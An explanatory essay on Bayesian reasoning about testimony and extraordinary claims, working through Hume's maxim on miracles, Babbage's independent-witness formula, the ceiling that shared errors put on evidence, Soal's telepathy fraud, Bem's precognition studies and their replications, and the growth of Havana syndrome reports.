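Millican, in *Weighing Up Hume's "Of Miracles"*, gives a version with numbers. A lottery has 1,000 tickets, and the clerk who takes down the winning number for the newspaper gets it wrong one time in 100. The paper prints 718. Before the draw, ticket 718 had a 0.1% chance of winning, and the chance of a mistake was 1%, ten times greater. According to the maxim, the holder of ticket 718 should not believe the paper. But there are two ways in which the paper could have come to print that number:

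- Ticket 718 won and the clerk got it right: 1/1,000 × 99/100 = 0.099%.
- Another ticket won, the clerk made a mistake, and the mistake happened to produce 718: 999/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/999 = 0.001%.

The first is 99 times as probable, so the holder can be 99% sure of having won. Hume's maxim leaves out the last factor in the second line, the chance that an error would produce this particular number. The number of tickets makes no difference to Price's newspaper reader, because with a million tickets both probabilities would be a thousand times smaller and the odds would still be 99 to 1, as they were for Laplace's witness.

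The same reasoning applies to most news. In April 1967 Foinavon, a 100-to-1 outsider, won the Grand National after a pile-up at the 23rd fence stopped all the leading horses. Millican supposes that the BBC made a mistake in 5% of its racing announcements. Beforehand, the result was much less likely than such a mistake, but listeners were right to believe the announcement because a mistaken announcer was very unlikely to name that horse and that fence.

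The size of the maxim's error depends on how many different mistakes a witness could make. Millican imagines a daily draw with four possible outcomes, each a hundred times rarer than the one before. A newspaper prints the right result 97% of the time and each of the three wrong results 1% of the time.

| Outcome | Share of draws | Chance that a report of it is true |
|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 99.99% |
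| B | 0.99% | 49% |
| C | 0.0099% | 0.95% |
| D | 0.000099% | 0.0096% |

Hume was right that the same source deserves less belief when it reports something rarer. But a report of B is about as likely to be true as false, even though the newspaper's errors are three times as common as B, because only about a third of those errors are false reports of B. The table also shows that Price was wrong to claim that an honest witness who is wrong one time in ten makes anything he reports 90% likely. The newspaper is right 97% of the time, but its reports of D are wrong more than 99.9% of the time.

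Millican therefore rewrites the maxim to say that testimony can make an unlikely event probable only if a false report of that particular event would be even less probable than the event itself. This is close to Babbage's comparison, but Millican offers it only as a minimum requirement. To apply it, we need to know how often people falsely report that sort of event, which is a question for psychology. Someone looking across a foggy Scottish loch at dusk, for example, may be much more inclined to mistake a floating log for a monster than a monster for a log. Price had similarly conceded that an event's improbability could tempt people to deceive, though he thought it did not weaken testimony directly.

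### Strong evidence in ordinary conversation

Mark Xu argues in *Strong Evidence is Common* that people get evidence as strong as the lottery report every day. Someone once asked Xu his name, and he told them. He puts the prior odds that a person is called Mark Xu at 1 to 1,000,000, which he thinks is generous, and guesses that afterwards the other person would have bet at 20 to 1 that his driving licence said "Mark Xu". To move the odds that far, his answer must have had a likelihood ratio of 20 million.

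One commenter, Duncan Sabien, felt there was some sleight of hand in this. The weak point is that Xu infers the strength of the evidence from how convinced somebody was, and people are sometimes convinced by poor evidence. But a direct estimate gives nearly the same answer. If one person in 20 gave a false name, and the false names were spread evenly over a million possibilities, someone not called Mark Xu would say "Mark Xu" about once in 20 million times, which makes the likelihood ratio about 20 million to one. False names are not really spread evenly, so the ratio would be far lower for a man who said he was Napoleon Bonaparte.

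The reply *Weak Evidence is Common* gives an opposite example, in which someone asked its author, "Are you evil?", and the author said no. The denial was weak evidence, since evil people would mostly say the same. According to the reply, strong evidence is common when the sources are mostly honest and the prior is tiny, as with names and capital cities.

Robin Hanson similarly argued that people seldom make a startling claim unless they have good reason to think it true, so the claim itself is already strong evidence. He thought the saying that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence was appropriate only where people too easily make claims that go beyond their evidence. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that it was appropriate whenever the prior is very low. He thought people were less likely to lie about a cup of coffee breaking a conservation law of physics than about a relative's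 death, and he had never heard of anyone lying about the coffee. A claim about the coffee would therefore be stronger evidence than a claim about the death, but its prior is so much lower that the evidence would still not be enough.

Hanson then modeled the dispute mathematically in *A Model of Extraordinary Claims*. A person receives an imperfect signal of how large the next disaster will be and announces an estimate. The person benefits from being accurate, but also from the attention that a bigger estimate brings. Listeners should mark the estimate down once for exaggeration and again because large disasters are rarer than small ones. The second correction is larger when the person is less rational. Neither correction depends on how unlikely the announced disaster is, which favors Hanson. But this result depends on assuming that mistaken people are fairly close to the truth. That is reasonable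 for estimates of earthquake damage, but not for mistaken reports of alien spacecraft, which aren't slight overestimates.

Hanson was mostly talking about the likelihood ratio and Yudkowsky about the prior, and Bayes' rule needs both. Hanson was right that a type of report is weak when its background rate is high, however strange or ordinary its subject. That is why the walker's report from the lighthouse had a ratio of only 10. Suppose she had instead described seven flashes followed by forty seconds of darkness, and the harbour records showed that this was the lighthouse's signal before it closed. Very few mistakes or inventions would match the records by luck, so her report would be much stronger evidence that somebody or something had worked the lamp. It would support the claim that the lamp had lit itself less strongly, because a trickster could also have read the records.

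### Several independent witnesses

Babbage thought that Hume had underestimated what a number of witnesses could do together. Let p be the chance that a witness reports the event if the claim is true, and q the chance that the same witness reports it if the claim is false. One report multiplies the odds by p/q. If the witnesses are independent, the chance that all n of them report the event is p multiplied by itself n times, or pⁿ, if the claim is true, and qⁿ if it is false. So, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Miracles* sets out,

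posterior odds = prior odds × (p/q)ⁿ

Suppose six people who have never met each say they saw the lighthouse lamp shining. Each report is as strong as the walker's, with a p of 50% and a q of 5%, which gives a ratio of 10. Together the six reports multiply the odds by 10⁶, so if the odds started at 1 to 1,000,000, they are now even. A seventh report makes them 10 to 1 in favour, and an eighth makes them 100 to 1. Earman's miracle, with a prior of 1 in 100 million, would need eight such reports to reach even odds.

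Weaker reports can do the same if there are enough of them. For the lighthouse claim, the numbers are:

| Likelihood ratio of each report | Reports needed for even odds | Reports needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 6 | 8 |
| 2 | 20 | 27 |
| 1.25 | 62 | 83 |
| 1.01 | 1,389 | 1,851 |

Babbage concluded in 1837 that if witnesses are independent and tell the truth more often than not, the agreement of enough of them would outweigh the improbability of a miracle. The mathematics is correct for any prior above zero, but it depends on both conditions.

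The first is that p is greater than q, which is not quite the same as the witness being truthful. A witness who reports only 5% of real events, but makes a false report in only 1% of cases where nothing happened, has a ratio of 5. A hotel owner who tells every guest about the ghost has a ratio of 1, because he would say it whether or not there was a ghost, and a thousand owners like him would not change the odds. The ratio can also be below 1. Real spies seldom tell strangers in a pub that they are spies, and fantasists often do, so a man's claim to be a spy in that setting lowers the odds that he is one.

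The second condition is independence. If the claim is true, one witness's report must not change the chance that another will report the same thing, and the same must be true if the claim is false. If all six people at the lighthouse saw the same trespasser's torch, the last five reports would add very little to the first.

The formula also counts only the witnesses who reported something. A statement that the lamp stayed dark, from someone equally well placed to see it, multiplies the odds by (1 − p)/(1 − q), here 50/95, or about 0.53. Four such statements more than cancel one report.

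### Does Hume's argument survive?

Earman argues in *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000) that any adequate theory of evidence must allow testimony, or some other evidence, to establish a UFO landing, a walk on water or a resurrection, though it should also give little credence to most actual reports of such things. He has no religious motive for arguing this.

Earman thinks we can learn which extraordinary claims to believe only by the slow work of checking cases one by one, though he understands why people want a single argument that disposes of them all. Charles Berlitz's book on the Bermuda Triangle sold several million copies. Larry Kusche's reply was never a bestseller, but it went through the disappearances individually and showed, for example, that the crew of another ship had watched the Raifuku Maru sink in a storm.

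Millican agrees that the maxim fails as Hume wrote it, but thinks Earman attacked a cruder argument than Hume's. Hume said that uniform experience amounts to a "proof" against a miracle, and Earman took this to mean that the miracle has a probability of zero. Millican points out that Earman left out a clause from a 1761 letter, in which Hume added that proofs come in degrees and that a stronger one overcomes a weaker. Millican also objects to the use of Babbage's formula, because even if the witnesses are independent, we have to know that they are. When followers of one religion report a miracle that favours it, we will almost always have more reason to suspect collusion or a common influence than to believe the miracle.

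Vanderburgh (2005), in *Of Miracles and Evidential Probability*, defends Hume's argument without revising it. He argues that Hume never meant his probabilities to be numbers. They belong to an older tradition, in which medieval lawyers counted one witness as half a proof and usually required two for a conviction. The scale in that tradition runs from "not proved" to "proved", and Bayes' rule does not apply to it. This reading protects Hume from Earman's calculations, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it also rules out one obvious way of showing that his argument works.

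Vanderburgh also rejects even odds as the point at which belief becomes reasonable, since few people would accept something that had a 49% chance of being false. This makes little difference to Babbage's result, because in the lighthouse example two more witnesses raise even odds to 100 to 1. Vanderburgh's stronger objection is that Earman's proof assumes the witnesses are honest and saw correctly, which we will never have adequate grounds to believe about witnesses to a miracle. The formula requires only that p be greater than q, so Babbage can allow for liars and poor observers, as long as their false reports are independent.

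The dispute is therefore mainly about independence. The philosopher Arif Ahmed argued in 2015 that even witnesses who have not conspired are never independent enough to undermine Hume's argument. He conceded in the same article that many reports could still do so if the force of each new one did not diminish too quickly.

Two of Hume's examples, which Vanderburgh discusses, show why it matters whether reports are independent. In the first, careful observers all over the world agree that there were once eight days of continual darkness. Hume thought it could be reasonable to believe them, though he would have looked for a natural cause. In the second, everyone reports that Queen Elizabeth has died, and a month later she is back on the throne. Hume would sooner suspect an enormous conspiracy than believe that she had risen from the dead. Both stories have many witnesses, but a single deception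 at court could explain every report of the queen's death, while the reports of darkness come from too many countries to be explained that way.

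## Why can a thousand positive reports still fail to persuade?

A thousand reports can fail to make a claim likely if a single mistake, bias or deception could have produced many of them. In Hume's story, for example, the people who report Queen Elizabeth's death could all be wrong for the same reason. Babbage's formula leaves out such shared errors because it assumes that witnesses are independent.

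### How many independent reports is a thousand worth?

Survey statisticians deal with a mild version of the problem. Ten people in one household tend to give similar answers, so an interviewer learns less from them than from ten strangers. The average of n independent answers has a variance of σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of a single answer. If any two answers have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average grows by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ. The n answers are then worth only as much as this many independent ones:

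effective number = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For case reports, ρ measures how strongly the witnesses' errors are correlated. It is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. With a ρ of only 0.1, 1,000 reports count as 1,000/(1 + 999 × 0.1), or about 10, independent reports. Collecting more adds little, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 10 here.

In the lighthouse example, suppose 1,000 people each give a weak report with a likelihood ratio of 2. If the reports were independent, they would multiply the odds by 2¹⁰⁰⁰, a number with 302 digits. Ten independent reports would multiply the odds by about 1,000, raising them from 1:1,000,000 to about 1:1,000.

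The formula is only a rough guide for testimony, because statisticians devised it for averages and it treats the ten remaining reports as fully independent. If each had a ratio of 10, like the walker's, together they would still multiply the odds by 10 billion and make the claim almost certain. A shared error can limit their combined strength to far less than that.

### The ceiling

Suppose there is one chance in 100 that a prankster has been putting a battery lantern in the lamp room for years. With either a prankster or a self-lighting lamp, each report has the same 50% chance as before, and with neither it has the same 5% chance of turning up through somebody's separate mistake. After n reports, the three explanations have these weights:

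- lamp lights itself: 0.000001 × 0.5ⁿ
- prankster: 0.01 × 0.5ⁿ
- separate mistakes: 0.99 × 0.05ⁿ

The probability of each explanation is its weight divided by the sum of all three.

| Reports | Lamp lights itself, if nobody considers a prankster | Lamp lights itself, with a prankster allowed for | Prankster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% |
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 109,000 | 9% |
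| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 11,000 | 91% |
| 6 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 99.98% |
| 1,000 | practically certain | 1 in 10,000 | 99.99% |

The first few reports make separate mistakes an unlikely explanation. After that, each new report is equally likely whether the claim is true or a prankster is responsible. The claim began 10,000 times less probable than the prankster, and it remains so however many people see the light.

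If a shared error has a prior probability of e and predicts the reports as well as the claim does, all the reports together cannot have a likelihood ratio above 1/e. Here, even a 1% suspicion of a prankster sets the limit at 100. For such reports to bring the claim to even odds, the prankster would have to be as improbable as the claim itself, one in a million, and it is hard to be that sure that nobody is playing a prank. A suspicion of fraud limits the evidence from a single result in the same way.

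### Mrs Stewart's 9,410 correct guesses

In *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, Jaynes applied the same reasoning to a famous experiment. Samuel Soal, a mathematics lecturer at London University, reported in the 1950s on Gloria Stewart, who had tried to guess which of five cards another person was looking at. Chance alone would give about 7,420 correct guesses in 37,100 trials, with a standard deviation of 77. She made 9,410. Her success rate was only 25.4% instead of 20%, but that is 25.8 standard deviations above the expected result.

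If telepathy let her guess correctly 25.36% of the time, each correct guess has a likelihood ratio of 0.2536/0.2, or 1.27, and each wrong guess has one of 0.7464/0.8, or 0.93. Each guess is weak evidence, but multiplying the ratios for 9,410 correct guesses and 27,690 wrong ones gives about 10¹³⁶. Jaynes's prior odds for telepathy were about 1 to 10 billion. If telepathy and luck were the only possibilities, his odds for telepathy should have risen to 10¹²⁶ to 1.

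Jaynes did not believe in Mrs Stewart's telepathy at all, and he thought his disbelief was rational. Her 9,410 correct guesses could have had other causes. Someone might have made mistakes in the records, left out the days when she did badly, or invented the results. She might have been amusing herself with a small mirror that the experimenters never noticed. Jaynes called all of these "deception", whether or not anyone intended it, and guessed that he could think of about a hundred versions that were not too far-fetched. He considered each one more probable than telepathy, and any of them could have produced the score about as easily.

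Suppose that all the deceptions together had a prior of 1 in 1,000. The score rules out luck, which leaves only deception and telepathy. Both become about a thousand times as probable as before, since they predict the score equally well. But telepathy rises only from 1 in 10 billion to 1 in 10 million, while deception rises from 0.1% to 99.99999%. A less impressive score would have left luck as the best explanation. Jaynes concluded that the less likely a result is by chance, the more strongly a reader with such priors should suspect deception.

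He admitted that his calculation was still naive because it treated the guesses as independent. Anyone who saw a steady surplus of correct guesses in the first few hundred trials would suspect a systematic cause and expect the surplus to continue, so later guesses would add less evidence. He thought this would change the numbers but not the conclusion.

### What Soal did

Soal did cheat, but the best-known evidence concerns a different subject, Basil Shackleton, whom he tested in 40 sessions between 1941 and 1943. The precautions looked exceptional: witnesses attended, and after each session somebody posted a handwritten copy of the score sheets to the Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad. The statistician Chris Scott (1988) recounts in *S.G. Soal* that a participant, Gretl Albert, said she saw Soal changing ones into fours and fives on the sheets. In 1973 Scott and a colleague found statistical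 traces of such changes in three sessions, including the one she had described. The changes could account for the whole effect in those three sessions.

Betty Markwick, another statistician, published the decisive evidence in 1978. Soal's supposedly random lists of cards contained long runs of digits that he had used before. Some of the repeated runs contained extra digits, which nearly always matched Shackleton's guesses.

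Nobody had examined Mrs Stewart's records in the same way when Jaynes died in 1998. The psychical researcher Donald West and Markwick went through them from 2000 onwards. According to West's Psi Encyclopedia article, *Samuel George Soal*, most of the score sheets and nearly all of the guess sheets were copies that Soal had made later, some with crude imitations of the witnesses' signatures. On the few original score sheets, some of the digits that counted as hits differed slightly in ink or alignment from the rest. Markwick suggested that Soal had swapped in false guess sheets during the sessions and altered digits that he had left faint on purpose.

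The evidence about Stewart is less direct than the evidence about Shackleton. The ink differences are subtle, although West could pick them out independently on sheets where Markwick had found them. Soal made the cruder alterations to hide the fact that his lists contained too few repeated digits, and they did not change the total score. But he forged enough of the paperwork that West thought nobody could trust any of the Stewart results. The Society for Psychical Research's *Dr Soal* still describes his experiments as the most impressive evidence for telepathy ever produced in the United Kingdom. Yet the tens of thousands of guesses and the testimony of a series of respectable witnesses all depended on sheets that Soal had prepared.

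Parapsychologists pointed out that other sciences have had frauds too, and nobody rejects those sciences because of them. Scott replied that in their field the existence of the thing studied is in doubt. A forged measurement of a metal's melting point does not make anyone wonder whether metals exist, because plenty of other evidence shows that they do. Soal's series had been the best controlled, so his exposure was also a reason to raise the prior probability of undetected deception in the others.

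### Is fraud always the better explanation?

Long before the exposure, the American chemist George Price had accused Soal of fraud on the basis of a general argument. In a 1955 article in *Science*, "Science and the Supernatural", he followed Hume in arguing that extrasensory perception contradicts modern science, so fraud must always be the more likely explanation of a positive result. He described several ways Soal could have cheated with the help of two other participants, though he had no evidence that Soal had.

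The psychologist Paul Meehl and the philosopher Michael Scriven replied in *Compatibility of Science and ESP* (1956) that Price's argument needs science to be both incompatible with telepathy and already complete and correct. His reasoning would protect any established theory from refutation. In 1887, for example, a physicist could have called Michelson and Morley liars when their experiment failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. The evidence for the physics of the day was stronger than the evidence that the two men were honest.

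They also noticed that Price's proposed remedy, ideal experiments run in front of a sceptical jury, could not work. By his own test, if the experiments succeeded, people should sooner believe that the jury was lying.

The physicist P. W. Bridgman, commenting after Meehl and Scriven, thought Hume's position irrefutable but suspected a different error. He would rather believe he had misunderstood probability than that telepathy was real. If he was right, the mistake would lie in the calculation that every card-guessing experiment relied on, so even honest, careful experimenters would make it.

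Price turned out to be right about Soal, although he published an apology to him in 1972, six years before the evidence of fraud came out. The objection to his general rule still stands, because he treated the chance of fraud as the same whoever did the experiment and however many people repeated it. Michelson and Morley could have lied about their results, but physicists who doubted them could build their own apparatus and check. If the chance of fraud in one laboratory is 1 in 100, the chance that three independent laboratories have all committed fraud is 1 in a million. Positive results from three such laboratories could therefore bring even the lighthouse claim to even odds, while a thousand witnesses to one man's lantern could not, because a single fraud could explain all their reports.

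### What a shared error does not predict

Getting past the ceiling takes evidence that would be likely if the claim were true and unlikely if the shared error were at work. Suppose that after the thousand reports, an engineer seals the tower and guards the stairs, and the lamp shines again. If the prankster could manage that only one time in 100, the odds of the claim against a prank improve from 1:10,000 to 1:100. If a laboratory in another city then locks the lamp in a vault and sees it shine, and the prankster could manage that too only one time in 100, the odds become even.

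But a battery hidden in the lamp's base would travel with it to the vault. Neither test would count against one, so someone would also have to take the lamp apart. Each new test deals with the errors it would expose, and the ceiling then depends on the most probable error that remains.

In principle, reports alone could make a self-lighting lamp more probable than a prankster if each report were slightly less likely with the prankster. If each had a 40% chance with the prankster and a 50% chance with the lamp, the likelihood ratio would be 1.25 in favour of the lamp, and 42 reports would bring the two to even odds. But a slightly busier prankster would make the reports just as likely as the lamp would. If one tenth of the 1% prior belonged to pranksters that busy, the ceiling on the lamp's probability would rise only to about 1 in 1,000.

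Jaynes once made an extraordinary claim himself. He and G. Larry Bretthorst found a way to analyse certain signals, such as those from nuclear magnetic resonance, that improved the resolution by several powers of ten. He thought colleagues would have believed them at once if they had claimed a 50% improvement, but people instead found it more probable that the two men were charlatans. They convinced people by giving away their computer programs, so that doubters could run the method on data of their own choosing, where a charlatan's method would have failed.

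### Bem's experiments on seeing the future

In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem published nine experiments, with more than 1,000 participants, that seemed to show people responding to future events. In the first, participants chose one of two curtains on a computer screen, and the computer then randomly picked which curtain would hide a picture. When the picture was erotic, participants chose the right curtain in 53.1% of 1,560 trials, against the 50% expected by chance. Even if the true rate was exactly 53.1%, that result has a likelihood ratio of only about 19 against chance. However, eight of the nine experiments gave positive results by the usual statistical standard.

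Wagenmakers, Wetzels and colleagues (2011) replied in the same journal with *Why Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data*, objecting that Bem had done some of his analysis after looking at the data. To show what a sceptic would require, they used an illustrative prior of 10⁻²⁰ for precognition, the ability to perceive future events. Jaynes's Mr Smith would need 20 correct answers in a row to raise that prior to even odds.

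Wagenmakers and colleagues also reanalysed the data with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is a likelihood ratio averaged over uncertain quantities, in this case the size of the effect if precognition exists. The result depends on how the average is weighted. Giving a lot of weight to large effects lowers the Bayes factor, because a small surplus of correct guesses is poor evidence for a large effect. With a standard weighting, they found the evidence "weak to nonexistent".

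In *Must Psychologists Change the Way They Analyze Their Data?* (2011), Bem, Utts and Johnson objected that this weighting put a 57% probability on very large effects, which nobody expected. With a weighting based on the effect sizes psychologists usually find, the combined Bayes factor was 13,669 in favour of precognition. Wagenmakers's group answered that their conclusion held when they varied the weighting, according to Bayesian Spectacles' *Yes, Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data*. Bem's side had the stronger argument about very large effects, but even a factor of 13,669 would raise a prior probability of 10⁻²⁰ only to about 10⁻¹⁶.

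In *Failing the Future*, Ritchie, Wiseman and French (2012) tried three times to repeat one of Bem's experiments, in which people seemed to remember words better if they practised them after the memory test. They had registered their plans in advance, and all three attempts failed. But *Feeling the future* (Bem, Tressoldi and colleagues, 2016) combined 90 experiments from 33 laboratories in 14 countries and found a Bayes factor of 5.1 billion in favour of precognition. Without Bem's own experiments, it was 3,853.

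| Prior odds for precognition | After a Bayes factor of 3,853 | After a Bayes factor of 5.1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000,000 (the lighthouse claim) | 1 to 260 | 5,100 to 1 |
| 1 to 10 billion (Jaynes on telepathy) | 1 to 2.6 million | about 1 to 2 |
| 1 to 10²⁰ (Wagenmakers's illustration) | 1 to 2.6 × 10¹⁶ | 1 to 20 billion |

These odds assume that precognition and chance are the only possibilities, which is the assumption Jaynes rejected in Mrs Stewart's case. Here the suspected shared error was more a set of research habits than fraud. Researchers who try several analyses and report the best one, or who leave disappointing experiments unpublished, will produce a surplus of positive results. Many laboratories had the same habits, so the number of laboratories protects against this error less than it seems to. If someone thinks there is a 10% chance that such habits could produce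 a collection like this one, then for that person all 90 experiments together cannot have a likelihood ratio above 10, whereas a believer can get 5.1 billion from the same data.

Bem and colleagues had anticipated the objection and responded appropriately, by looking for evidence that selective reporting would not predict. They calculated that it would take 544 unreported experiments to reduce the average effect to a trivial size, and seven of their eight other tests found no serious sign of selective reporting. But the effect was only 0.09 standard deviations overall and 0.06 without Bem's own work, so several small biases could account for it and be hard to detect. Other critics had calculated that eight successes in nine experiments was improbably many for effects and samples of that size, which suggested that Bem had left out some failures. Bem denied this, saying he had omitted one exploratory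 experiment and had reported it at a conference.

Some critics concluded that because Bem's work met psychology's normal standards, psychologists had to change their beliefs about either time or those standards. Most psychologists found it easier to doubt the standards, and the controversy helped start the reforms of the following decade.

### Replications that both sides designed

The Transparent Psi Project set out to remove the suspected errors before collecting any data. Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science*, asked 15 people who believed in Bem's explanation and 14 who did not to agree on how to repeat his curtain experiment. The panel, which included Bem, also approved in advance the wording of the conclusion for each possible result, which is close to what Truzzi had wanted believers and critics to do. The software sent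 every guess straight to a public archive that recorded any change. Experimenters had to submit a video of a practice session, and outside auditors checked the work.

Ten laboratories in nine countries tested 2,115 people, who chose the right curtain in 49.89% of 37,836 trials with erotic pictures. If the true rate had been the 53.1% that Bem reported, this result would have been about 12 standard deviations below the expected value. The data were 72 times as probable under random guessing as under better-than-chance performance.

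A positive result would have been hard to explain by selective reporting or flexible analysis, so it could have raised the odds well above the ceiling that applied to the 90 earlier experiments. The negative result carries so much weight for the same reason. Kekecs and colleagues acknowledge that they could have missed a very small effect. If people guess right 50.2% of the time, a study of this design would, more than half the time, wrongly find strong evidence that they guess at chance.

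Some parapsychologists think that believers score above chance and sceptics below it, so that the two groups cancel out. The researchers found no sign of this. People who did well on their odd-numbered trials were no more likely to do well on the even-numbered ones, and the experimenter's belief in psychic powers made no difference.

The newest replications are larger still and produced one odd result. *Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol* (Walleczek, von Stillfried and colleagues, including Kekecs, 2025) reports three online studies. In the first, participants scored slightly below chance, at 49.48%. The researchers had not predicted this, so they made it the hypothesis of a second study with 127,000 trials, and participants again scored below chance, at 49.65%. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide in about 1 study in 77. When a random number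 generator replaced the participants, its results stayed close to 50%, which made a software fault less likely.

A third study, with 217,800 trials, found a rate of 50.07%. That result is more than a thousand times as probable if the true rate is 50% as if it is 49.65%, while the second study's result favoured 49.65% by a factor of only about 22. The combined rate for all 420,472 trials with erotic pictures is about 49.9%, within one and a half standard deviations of chance. Walleczek and colleagues think a statistical fluke is the more plausible explanation for the second study's result, but they classify it as an "unidentified laboratory phenomenon" because they did not establish its cause.

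They also describe how a believer might explain all three studies. Participants may have used precognition to avoid the erotic pictures in the second, and the experimenters' own psychic influence may have suppressed the effect in the third. Nobody can rule this out. But if psychic influence can push scores up, down or back to chance, it predicts no particular result. And if it fades whenever controls are strict, it predicts the same pattern as ordinary bias, so finding that pattern can't favour either explanation.

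## What does a rising number of reports show?

When Kekecs and colleagues repeated Bem's curtain experiment, they knew how many guesses people had made, so they could work out how many should be right by luck. Case reports come without any such total, because nobody records how many people passed the lighthouse and saw nothing, or saw something and kept quiet. The number of reports that reach an investigator depends on three things:

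reports = people exposed × chance of something to report × chance of reporting it

Suppose 2,000 people a year walk past the lighthouse after dark. One in 20 sees something that could pass for a light in the tower, such as the moon on the glass, and one in 20 of those people tells the harbour office. That makes five reports a year. The council then opens a coastal path, and the number of walkers doubles to 4,000. A new hotel across the bay keeps its windows lit, so one walker in 10 now sees a glint. The local paper prints the story with the harbour office's telephone number, and one in five of the people who see a glint calls it. The office now gets 80 reports a year, sixteen times as many as before, although the lamp has never been lit in that time.

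If the claim is true, it adds to the middle factor, but it rarely predicts growth. A lamp that lit itself once a month ten years ago should still light about once a month today, so even a believer has to attribute most of the rise in reports to the path, the hotel and the newspaper. The same goes for the growth in UAP reports since the US government began to collect them. A rise is better evidence when the claim predicts it, for example if the claim is that a hostile country is building more of some weapon.

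### Havana syndrome

In late 2016, a group of American diplomats in Cuba began to report vertigo, extreme headaches and other symptoms like those of a head injury (Lillis, *Gabbard rescinds Biden-era intel assessments that were skeptical about 'Havana Syndrome'*). Some people with the condition describe a sudden high-pitched noise or intense pressure in the head before the symptoms began. Officials suspected an attack with an unknown weapon. The government calls these events anomalous health incidents, but most people call them Havana syndrome.

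By mid-2018 the State Department had confirmed 26 cases in Cuba. Three years later the CIA's director, William Burns, spoke of about 200 worldwide. In September 2021 the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, wrote to everyone in his department, close to three million people, describing the symptoms and asking for prompt reports. The following month a new law, the HAVANA Act, allowed the government to pay people who had suffered brain injuries. By January 2022 the CIA was working through about 1,000 reports, and the total is now more than 1,400, according to *What the House report says about Havana Syndrome* (Silverman, 2026).

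An expanding campaign of attacks could produce that growth, and so could the appeal for reports. Headaches, dizziness and ringing ears are common. If one in 100 of the three million had a sudden, unexplained spell of these symptoms in a year, and one in 30 of those reported it, the department would receive 1,000 reports without any attack. Both rates are invented, and the real ones are unknown. Ordinary noises could also prompt reports. In 2019 the biologists Alexander Stubbs and Fernando Montealegre-Z matched a recording of the sound that diplomats had heard in Cuba to the call of a local cricket.

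US intelligence agencies have assessed the reports in detail twice. The National Intelligence Council's *Updated Assessment of Anomalous Health Incidents* (2023) covered hundreds of incidents. In some key cases the agencies had comprehensive information about the location, and they found no sign of an adversary there. They thought existing medical conditions, ordinary illnesses and environmental factors had probably caused the symptoms, though they accepted that people had reported honestly. One agency had little confidence in this explanation because it could not tell how many reports came from hypervigilance, which means watching oneself closely for signs of harm.

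The National Intelligence Council's *Updated Assessment of Anomalous Health Incidents, as of December 2024* (2025) kept most of these judgements, but two agencies changed theirs.

| | March 2023 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Five agencies | "very unlikely" that a foreign adversary was responsible (moderate or moderate-to-high confidence) | the same |
| One agency | "unlikely" (low confidence) | "roughly even chance" that a foreign actor used a novel weapon on a small number of people (low confidence) |
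| One agency | "unlikely" (low confidence) | "roughly even chance" that a foreign actor has developed such a weapon, but "unlikely" that anyone has used it in these incidents (low confidence) |

Two former officials identified one of the dissenters as the National Security Agency, according to KEYT, a Californian television station.

The directive that governs the agencies' language defines "very unlikely" as 5% to 20%, "unlikely" as 20% to 45% and "roughly even chance" as 45% to 55%. Moving from "unlikely" to even odds therefore takes a likelihood ratio of at most 4. Both agencies changed their judgments because of new intelligence about foreign research on directed-energy weapons, which use beams such as radio waves. Neither cited the number of reports. All seven agencies agreed that years of work had produced no compelling intelligence tying a foreign actor to any particular incident.

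The best argument for an attack does not depend on the total number of reports either. The first people in Havana fell ill before the appeal for reports and before there was any money to claim. In 2022 a panel of experts found that pulsed electromagnetic energy could plausibly explain some incidents, and the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Sean Savett on Anomalous Health Incidents* (2025) stressed that known causes do not easily explain a subset of them. Lillis reports that in the last days of the Biden administration, officials spent more than $10 million on a device that produces pulsed radio waves and contains Russian components. The device makes an attack more feasible but is not evidence that anyone used one. A sceptic could also reply that colleagues in one embassy talk to each other, so the first reports were not independent.

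### Brain scans and diluted evidence

Medical tests could have settled part of the argument. Michael Hoffer, a specialist at the University of Miami, examined some of the first patients in 2017 and found injuries like those that bomb blasts cause. *Neuroimaging Findings in US Government Personnel With Possible Exposure to Directional Phenomena in Havana, Cuba* (Verma et al., 2019) compared brain scans of 40 patients with those of 48 healthy people and found average differences, including in the volume of white matter. Critics objected to the methods of the early studies. In their 2023 assessment, the intelligence agencies acknowledged that these first medical opinions had been central to their suspicion of an attack.

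The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, then ran a larger study. *Neuroimaging Findings in US Government Personnel and Their Family Members Involved in Anomalous Health Incidents* (Pierpaoli et al., 2024) compared 81 people who had reported incidents with 48 who had not and found no significant difference in their brain scans. A companion paper found that people who had reported incidents had worse balance and more fatigue, depression and post-traumatic stress than those who had not, but similar results on most other tests.

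This result is evidence against an attack only to the extent that an attack would have shown up in the scans, as with the nights when the lamp stayed dark on camera. Half of the participants had their scans more than 80 days after the incident, by which time some damage might have healed. A bigger problem is that the group may have mixed victims with people who had ordinary illnesses. If five of the 81 were victims of a weapon that shifted some brain measurement by one standard deviation, and the other 76 were not, the group's average would shift by only 0.06 standard deviations, about a sixth of the margin of error in a comparison of this size. Each mistaken report that an appeal brings in makes a real effect harder to detect, so a growing number of reports can make the claim they seem to support harder to test.

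### What 2026 added

In June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, withdrew both assessments. Lillis reports that her office, in a memo, accused their writers of leaving out relevant intelligence, suppressing other analyses and relying on an ethically flawed medical study. NIH had closed its study in 2024 after an internal review found that some participants had felt coerced into joining. NIH director Jay Bhattacharya welcomed the withdrawal and complained that the 2023 assessment had misrepresented the agency's work, according to New India Abroad's *NIH chief Bhattacharya welcomes retraction of Havana Syndrome assessment*.

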